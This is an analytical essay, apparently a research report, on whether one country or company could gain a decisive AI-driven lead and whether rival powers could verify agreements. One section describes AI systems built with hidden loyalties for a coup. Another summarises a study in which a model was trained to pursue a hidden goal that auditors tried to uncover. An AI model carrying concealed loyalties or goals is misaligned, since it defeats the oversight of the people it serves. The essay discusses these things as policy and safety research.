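How much consolidation would add depends on which of these conditions holds. If holdings are safe and the sides do not race for the same territory, a handicap has to be fairly large to matter. For B to end up half A's size, its growth rate would have to be about 2.3% lower than A's if A grows by a factor of 10^13, or about 1% lower if A grows by a factor of 10^30. Here, 1% lower means growing at 1.98% instead of 2%. If the handicap is less than a tenth of these sizes, a world government could do very little for B that B could not do for itself.

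In a race for the same stars, the critical speed penalty is around one part in a billion. In such a race, a small difference in wealth may matter more than any difference in values. If conquest stays easy, even a tiny handicap matters, because it compounds for as long as the competition lasts.

The middle case may not require a lasting world order. Hanson expected in 2008 that the mix of strategies among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". If defence is easy, that era might end when the last reachable systems are claimed. If the parties agreed before launch who would go in which direction, they would take separate routes, and a civilisation 1% slower than its rival would lose about 3% of the volume instead of nearly all of it. The parties would still have to stop anyone from leaving early for the other side's half of the sky.

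## Could one power get far enough ahead?

On the dominant-power view, one actor pulls so far ahead during the AI transition that nobody else can stop it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes two ways of thinking about such a lead. In the first, AGI resembles earlier technologies, so rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage wears away, and only the speed of this is in doubt. In the second, AGI lets the leader entrench its position permanently. Much depends on how fast the leader grows, because a lead of a given number of months can matter very little if growth is slow and be almost decisive if it is fast.

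### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is L months behind. If output doubles every D months, the leader has fitted in L/D more doublings than its rival, so it is larger by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Doubling time | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 3 years | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
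| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. At that speed, a country with a year's lead produces about 2% more than its rival. If output doubled every month, the same lead would mean producing about four thousand times as much.

The leader's size relative to its rival's increases only while growth is speeding up, and it shrinks when growth slows. If the doubling time fell from four months to one and later rose to 30 years, a rival that stayed four months behind throughout would fall from half of the leader's size to a sixteenth, then climb back to within 1% of it. On this simple picture, the leader must do something that outlasts its lead, such as conquering its rival or claiming territory, before the lead shrinks.

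A rival may catch up by copying the leader, or fall further behind if the leader's AI systems speed up the leader's research.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

Better algorithms and training data let the same chips produce more capable AI. In their 2025 paper *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and Thomas Houlden modelled what would happen once AI systems could do all the research behind these improvements. They assumed that automation would at first speed up software progress by between 2 and 32 times, with 8 as the middle guess, and that each doubling of total research effort would bring between 0.4 and 3.6 doublings of software efficiency, with 1.2 as the middle guess. If this second number is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, because each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires.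 They also guessed that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reached its limits.

Sampling from these ranges gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Davidson calls the estimate of the limits especially speculative, and a wider range for that estimate would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

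*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to estimate the size of a lead. The computing power used to train a leading model has grown four- to fivefold a year, and each year algorithms have needed about a third as much computing power as the year before to get the same result. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute" by 12 to 15 a year. At that pace, a developer six months behind has a little over a quarter of the leader's effective compute. If three years of progress took one year, the leader would have about 50 times as much as a developer six months behind, and if ten years took one, about 450,000 times as much. Nobody knows how such gaps would translate into weapons or wealth.

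Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration of this kind has already begun. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The loop accelerates without extra people or chips only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The return to research, meaning growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues use 1.
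- The gain in capability from better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests. Each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms is worth about 6.5 points.
- The extra research that each additional point makes possible, for which almost no direct evidence exists.

The third number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research per point. To estimate its actual size roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the AI company Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring of 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham's team thinks the engineers probably overestimated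 the gain. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold to reach the threshold.

This result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improved tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If Ho is right and research effort still only tripled, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, and the 9% estimate already exceeds it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than 15%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

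Even if AI research crosses the threshold, the acceleration may stop quickly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing power, overall efficiency would only about double. Progress may also be confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A country could then have a huge lead in software and a small one in shipbuilding. Still, Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress does accelerate, a slight difference in skill between AI companies or states could become a large difference in power.

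### From software to factories

A leader would need machines as well as programs to dominate other countries. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast machines could multiply if labour were free. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He says in a Forethought interview that this figure holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

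With a one-year doubling time, a six-month lead is only a 1.4-fold advantage. Growth might later become much faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week. They expect AI systems to first direct human workers, then run machines that build copies of themselves, and finally manufacture things atom by atom.

Today's industry is much slower. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Output cannot rise far above this trend until new factories open, and a shortage of high-precision gears called reducers limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is still about 30 times current production. So a country that leads in AI would probably spend its first years building factories, and its rivals could copy its software in that time. Davidson and MacAskill also consider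 whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output through growth alone, without attacking anyone. That would be an extreme case of differential growth, so selection on values would continue until the leader was strong enough to stop it.

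The argument that one country could get far enough ahead depends on growth that feeds on itself. After AGI, a country could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, so the larger country would grow faster. In Forethought's model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the leader starts with 60% of world output, its share reaches 86% by the time its economy has grown tenfold and 98% after a hundredfold. A leader that starts with 51% must grow about a thousandfold to reach 98%. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and the argument fails if they are right.

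To get far enough ahead, a country or bloc also needs more than half of world output at the start, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. If the United States went alone with 25% of world output, the other 75% could outgrow it. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Forethought's precedent for one country rising so far is Britain, whose share of world output it says rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise, it estimates, would take the United States to about 70%. (The ratio of American output to everyone else's is 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or a 73% share. Multiplying the 25% share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%.) The size of Britain's rise depends heavily on the starting date. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share at about 1% in 1500, 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820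 and 9% in 1870. An eightfold rise seems to require starting around 1500, long before industrialisation. From 1700 the rise is about threefold, which would take the United States only to about 50%, right at the threshold.

Britain also lost its economic lead in the 1870s, when the United States overtook it, partly by using technology that Britain had developed. But at its height the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land, so a country with a modest share of world output can gain a great deal of power over places that have not industrialised.

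The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that rivals can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, a single published chart of its performance made such systems much easier to reproduce. American firms would also want to sell their AI abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI system might teach German workers to build better robots, which would then be in Germany.

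Secrets might be easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because few people would know them. Governments have also shown some willingness to restrict sales. Binder notes that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's controls on AI chips.

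Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines every country's output falling to a third of its previous level. The leader would then need about 19 months to recover if its output doubled every year, or about seven weeks if it doubled every month. A bloc might still hesitate, because excluding others would set a precedent for excluding its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later exclude the remaining 25. A single country has less to fear, since its government can prevent such a split.

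Territory in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that briefly produced 90% of world output could claim 90% of the Solar System's energy and keep it after its rivals caught up on technology. It might claim even more than 90% if being first is a large enough advantage. Another Forethought discussion considers why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use.

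Forethought thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though this is less likely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If the machinery took a year to double, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

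### How long leads last now

Leads among AI companies are currently short. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder (*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

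Another measure is the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI once put it at three months, and its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four months, or 8 index points. Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) reports that the best open model trails by six to seven months in hacking ability, which matters more to armies than average performance does.

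On the same index, China trails the United States by about six months. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, roughly what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025. The margins of error on both scores run from about 151 to 160, so the true lag could be much shorter or longer. The best American score by then was about 8 points higher than Qwen's. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in effective compute, that is about a 3.5-fold difference, close to what a six-month lag implies at the current pace.

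These lags do not measure military power. Companies may have much better models than the ones they release, so the real gap could be larger. A country with more chips could also run many more copies of an equally good model. But armed forces take years to adopt new systems, so a country six months behind on tests may not be behind in the field. Above all, a six-month lead in AI would not protect the leader's cities from missiles that a rival has already built.

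The short lags make it unlikely that any company or country has a decisive advantage today, but they are weaker evidence about the future. If progress sped up, the same six-month lag would become far more dangerous, as the table above shows. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists competitors quickly catching up as one possible outcome after the first AGI, along with much more drastic ones.

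### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but never turned it into world rule. In those years the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

Part of the reason is that the United States had few atomic bombs during its monopoly. According to declassified government figures, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

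So the United States lacked the means as well as the will for an easy victory, which makes its restraint weaker evidence that a country with an overwhelming lead would hold back. The American stockpile doubled about every eight or nine months between 1946 and 1949. If it had doubled every month, 9 bombs would have become more than 9,000 in ten months, and American leaders would have faced a very different choice.

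The American nuclear monopoly also ended partly through copying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed its plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely followed it. A few spies helped the Soviet Union close a four-year gap, which is eight times the present gap between the United States and China in AI.

A country seeking dominance now would face rivals with nuclear weapons, some of them on submarines. It would need to find the submarines, intercept the missiles or disable their launch systems, and be confident that it had succeeded almost completely. A rival that could still deliver a few dozen warheads would have some power to refuse its demands. AI and cheap rockets might erode that protection, for example through space-based interceptors, though a rival that saw them going up might act before they were ready.

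### Stopping the leader by sabotage

A power that expects to fall hopelessly behind in AI faces Fearon's preventive-war problem, but it can turn to sabotage, which is less drastic than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already deters attempts at dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to spy on its projects, corrupt its training runs, hack the power supply of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them.

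They propose making this deterrence more stable. States would agree on a ladder of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic. If deterrence worked, no state would gain a decisive lead, and the standoff might lead to an agreement. But it would have to keep working for as long as a decisive lead remained possible.

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that outsiders can count chips and data centres but may miss a breakthrough in algorithms, as many people did with the efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A rival could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. Faster progress makes these problems worse. If three years of progress at today's pace took one year, a rival that needed six months to notice and decide would be responding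 to a project that had already made another 18 months of progress.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, are also sceptical in their reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Nuclear deterrence works largely because nobody doubts what a nuclear attack would do, whereas sabotage might delay a project by a few weeks or by years. The victim can also repair the damage, spread its computers over more sites and retaliate. A six-month delay would cancel a six-month lead, but the leader could pull ahead again.

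Even so, the threat of sabotage makes a quiet victory less likely. Forethought's analysis of one country outgrowing the rest leaves out military intervention, and several years of growth towards 90% of world output would give others plenty of warning. Rivals would have the least time for sabotage if the decisive lead came from software alone, developed in a few buildings within months.

### Seizing power from within

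A group that wanted dominance might find its own government easier to overcome than a foreign one. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

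A group inside an AI company or government would need a much smaller lead to take control of its own country than to dominate the world. It would only have to stay ahead of that country's institutions until it had control. The public lead in AI changes hands every seven weeks or so, which suggests that exclusive access would be hard to keep for long. But an unreleased model might give its owners more time, and hidden loyalties do not depend on a lead at all, since a system could carry them through years of ordinary use.

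A coup in one country would not end selection among countries, though it could make global dominance more likely. Forethought points out that democratic governments trying to outgrow the rest of the world would struggle to block profitable sales abroad, because firms, voters and allies would object. A group that had seized power could ignore their objections, and obedient AI systems would run the economy on its behalf. In Gultasli's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson describes the threat to democracy and the rivalry between the United States and China as parts of the same upheaval.

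Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that include rules making government AI systems obey the law rather than an individual, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access for several institutions to the most powerful systems. This shared access would also make it harder for one country to keep its technology to itself.

### What would settle the question

The most informative number would be how much research each gain in AI capability adds. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what randomised trials show about productivity. If the research gain stayed well above 15% per point with the number of chips held constant, a sudden software lead would be much more plausible. A figure that rose and then fell back would suggest a short spurt.

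Epoch AI's data already allow regular checks on how far China lags behind the United States. If progress doubled in speed and China stayed six months behind, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow from about 3.7-fold to about 13-fold. If the lag shrank in proportion to the speedup, the advantage would stay the same, and copying would be keeping pace with progress. The strongest warning sign would be a lag that grew as progress accelerated.

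An early industrial lead matters more the faster robots and the factories that make them multiply. They now double every three years, so a six-month lead puts the leader 12% ahead. If the doubling time fell to a few months, an early lead would matter a lot, especially if one country or bloc already had more than half of world output and was blocking exports of both machines and AI.

Military dominance would be harder to see coming because governments keep most of the evidence secret. The signs would be reliable tracking of submarines, successful tests of missile defence against hundreds of warheads at once, or an act of sabotage that delayed a major AI project for a year or more. Whose orders an army's AI systems would follow would also be secret, unless outside inspectors could test them.

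## Could rival powers verify and enforce an agreement?

No power has a decisive lead today, which leaves time for a bargain. A bargain that fixed the powers' relative strength would last only if each could see whether the others were complying, and if cheating or leaving would do a power more harm than good. The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which fixed the relative size of the world's biggest navies.

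### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more battleships, then the main symbol of military power. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building, scrap ships that he named and fix their fleets in proportion. France and Italy also signed the resulting treaty. Its text, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922), sets these limits:

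| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 barred its signatories, with a few exceptions, from starting new battleships for ten years. After that, each country had to tell the others when it began a replacement and how large the ship would be. The treaty had no inspectors, but it hardly needed them because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the navies scrapped their ships exactly as the treaty required.

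The treaty dealt with a gap in fleet growth as well as fleet size. American shipyards could outbuild everyone else's, so an unlimited race would probably have left Japan with far less than three fifths of the American fleet. The Japanese navy wanted seven tenths, but *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes naval officials in Tokyo conceding during the talks that Japan could not compete in numbers. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw even the lower ratio as a way to restrain stronger rivals. Japan was like the slower-growing power in the earlier example, which gets its best terms by signing early.

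The United States was growing faster, so its decision to sign is harder to explain. According to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), it gave up 771,000 tons of battleships, while Britain gave up 591,000 and Japan 415,000. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the American building programme anyway. Costlow, who is sceptical of arms control, concludes that treaties mostly confirm limits governments have already chosen. A country that expected AI to make it enormously rich would have less reason to choose such limits.

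American codebreakers also made a deal easier by reading Japan's cables, so Hughes knew what Tokyo would accept. This removed one side's uncertainty about its opponent's resolve, the kind of uncertainty Fearon blames for many wars. The three main naval powers also promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it much harder for any of them to attack another across the ocean.

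### How the competition moved

The agreement was weakest on cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. Britain wanted 70 to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the dispute grew so heated that the negotiators dropped any limit on the number of smaller warships. They only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and its guns to 8 inches.

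Navies then built up to those limits. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design and meant its cruisers to substitute for the battleships it could not have. Competition also grew in destroyers and submarines.

Suppose A and B each have 100 units of military power, and a treaty with a gap of this kind freezes 80 units on each side. B's other 20 units stay the same, while A's grow by 10% a year. A will hold 57% of the total after ten years and 81% after thirty. Without the treaty, if all of A's power grew at that rate and B's stayed the same, A would hold 72% and 95%. The treaty slows the shift but does not stop it, because A's unfrozen power eventually outgrows its frozen power.

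The powers tried to close the gap at a conference in Geneva in 1927, but it failed, largely over cruisers. In London in 1930 they agreed that Japan could have almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. The Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to get this treaty approved. Six weeks after it was approved, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of the wound. Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed the ratios since 1922, led a faction that stripped the treaty's supporters of their influence in the navy.

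Japan could leave the Washington treaty without cheating, because any member could end it for everyone with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its ambassador explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system. In a *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934), Secretary of State Cordell Hull expressed regret and acknowledged Japan's right to leave. Japanese delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936, after the United States and Britain refused them an equal limit. The treaty expired that December, a little over 13 years after it took effect.

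Historians disagree about why the treaty failed. Costlow blames Britain and the United States for building too few warships in the 1930s, which tempted Japan to try to overtake them. The U.S. Naval Institute's history puts more weight on politics and economics. In the 1920s governments expected lower spending to bring prosperity, and in the 1930s they found that spending, even on warships, revived their economies. In both accounts, the treaty depended on its members' changing interests because it had no penalty for leaving.

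### Why some treaties lasted longer

Most treaties do not fix the relative strength of great powers, but three later ones show how much an agreement depends on verification and on what its parties could gain by cheating.

| Treaty | What it limits | How members check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | Inspectors account for nuclear material | Nine countries have the bomb, far fewer than many people feared |
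| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No routine inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Trade and production reports, air samples | Countries have stopped making nearly all of them |

The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Other countries had no right to inspect Soviet laboratories, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines.

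Inspections do not guarantee enforcement. In 1992, inspectors found signs that North Korea had hidden plutonium, but the country later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Montreal Protocol was easier to enforce. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of a banned gas had risen, and they traced much of the rise to eastern China without entering a factory. Emissions soon fell again. The protocol also paid poorer members to switch and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Industry could find substitutes for the banned products, and no country could have dominated the world by making more of them.

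The penalty for cheating matters as much as the chance of detection. Suppose a country holds half of everything under a treaty. If it cheats and nobody notices in time, it takes everything. If the others catch it, they cut its share. A country that cared only about its average share would cheat unless the chance of being caught were high enough.

| A's share after the others catch it | Chance of detection needed to deter A |
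|---|---|
| 50% (no penalty) | 100% |
| 45% | 91% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 0% | 50% |

A heavy penalty can deter cheating even if checking is far from perfect. But the other powers must be able to impose the penalty, for example by cutting off supplies or sabotaging data centres, and they must act before the cheat is too strong to punish. Annual inspections would be too infrequent if a hidden industry could double every month.

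### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to control than germs because a handful of factories make the most advanced ones, using machines that come almost entirely from one Dutch company, and large AI systems need thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

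A state could probably hide a site large enough to repeat the training of GPT-4. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with their cooling, draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could finish that training in about two months, if outside estimates of the computing it required are right.

Registered chips take little work to check. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them. Inspectors who choose 300 chips at random and ask to see each one have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. These inspections would not find chips that were never registered because someone smuggled them, made them in a secret factory or bought them before the agreement. An agreement signed late would start with many more unregistered chips.

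### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Owners would declare their workloads, and inspectors could watch a site's power use, heat and network traffic from outside. The draft also suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while a small group of chips can run a finished model.

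Developers may find ways around such limits. Some already train models across distant sites with much less communication between them, and some recent training methods spend most of their computing power running the model to produce practice answers, which looks like ordinary use. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. If they keep cutting the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, then after five years the same limit will allow training that would have needed about 240 times as much computing power at the start.

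Inspectors can check a declared training run more directly. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors repeat some of the stretches between copies on trusted computers and compare the results. If a developer had faked a tenth of the stretches, repeating 30 at random would expose it about 96% of the time. Repeating 1% of a billion-dollar run would cost roughly $10 million, far less than an arms race would. The developer would mainly object to the loss of secrecy, since the inspectors would handle the model and its data.

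*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists verification methods that will be ready in time only if researchers start on them early. If that work is delayed, governments that decide to sign an agreement in a crisis might have no trusted way to check compliance and no time to wait for one.

Both proposals mainly aim to make AI development safe, so neither would stop one power from outgrowing the other. If two countries stopped training AI models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run about ten times as many AI workers and use them to build factories. A treaty to keep the powers level would have to cap the total number of chips and also cover robots, power stations and eventually industry in space, which are harder to check. Inspectors have no experience measuring a whole economy when its government wants to hide its size.

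### Programs that cheat

Secrecy also complicates nuclear inspections. Before a country destroys a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real, but a full scan would reveal the design. One solution is an *information barrier*, a program that compares the scan with a reference and reports only whether they match. Both sides have to trust the program, much as they would have to trust a jointly built treaty bot.

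The 2015 Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write innocent-looking programs in C, a widely used programming language, that would secretly misbehave. According to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver 2016), each entry had to compare two gamma-ray spectra, which are lists of how many rays a detector counted at each energy. The program had to work properly in general but accept a fake warhead under conditions that a cheating country could arrange. The contest received more than 40 entries.

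The winning entry, by Linus Åkesson, was only 66 lines long, according to his *Faking Fissile Material* (2016). One file in his program stored each count as an eight-byte number, and another read the same data as four-byte numbers. As a result, the comparison ignored the upper half of the spectrum and compressed the remaining counts so that 10 and 1,000 looked similar. A cheat could remove most of the plutonium, leave a little behind and add another material that emitted rays in the ignored half. The program would detect enough total radiation, compare only the lower half and report a match. The rest of the code was a standard method of comparing spectra.

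Some other entries depended on conditions outside the program. One gave a false yes if somebody set the computer's clock back during the scan. Inspection experts told the organisers that they could not rule out such tampering, because one side has physical custody of the machine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group that sponsored the contest, noted in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that nobody had set standards for writing or reviewing such programs.

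The contest shows that such tricks exist, but it did not measure how often they would get past a hostile team with months to look. Stricter tools would probably have caught Åkesson's mismatch. *Formal verification* goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Researchers proved this for about 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, which took roughly 20 person-years. An attempt to prove that Åkesson's warhead program always rejects spectra that differ by more than a set amount would have failed.

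But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody can yet state mathematically what it means for an AI system to uphold a treaty. Proofs about a large neural network are also difficult because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. And a proof about the program wouldn't rule out tampering with the computer's clock or chip.

Tests can still reveal a good deal about neural networks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. This favours joint building, because partners could give each other that access. But the study used one model with a fairly simple goal, and a state might work for years to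 hide a goal better.

### Agents that read each other's code

If AI systems can read each other's code, each could in principle see whether the other will keep a promise. Researchers study this with *open-source games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. In an ordinary single game, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if each submits a program that cooperates only when the other program is identical to it, both earn $3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most $1, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*, an idea that *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) traces to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

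The identical-program rule is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end cooperation. Programs that analyse each other have had mixed results. In a 2013 tournament, programs of any kind received each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. In a later tournament, players instead had a safe way to simulate their opponents.

Language models seem better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for two-player games and found that the programs could read an opponent's code and adapt to its strategy. But models that are good at reading code may still not be willing to cooperate. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark that tested four ways of sustaining cooperation among language models: repeated play, reputation, mediators and binding contracts.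 Models that reasoned better defected more readily when they played only once. A bargain over the whole future might be close to a game played once, so more capable negotiators may have a greater need for a binding contract.

An army's AI system would be much longer and harder to read than the programs in these games, but the identical-program rule may still be the most useful part for a treaty. Two governments could agree on one enforcement program, and computers can easily confirm that two copies are identical. The governments would still need to know that the program was sound when they approved it, and that the other side's missiles and drones were running it.

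### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI has so far mostly produced agreements to keep talking. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

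The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

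In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no breakthrough. One financial news site, BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, without specific rules, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump told a meeting of Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

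None of this limits either country's growth, and the United States is trying to widen the gap. Three days before the summit, it announced that it would require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, to stop Chinese firms from using them there. China threatened to retaliate, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Tracking chips abroad would teach American officials some of the skills a treaty needs, but China has little reason to help with a system built to hold it back.

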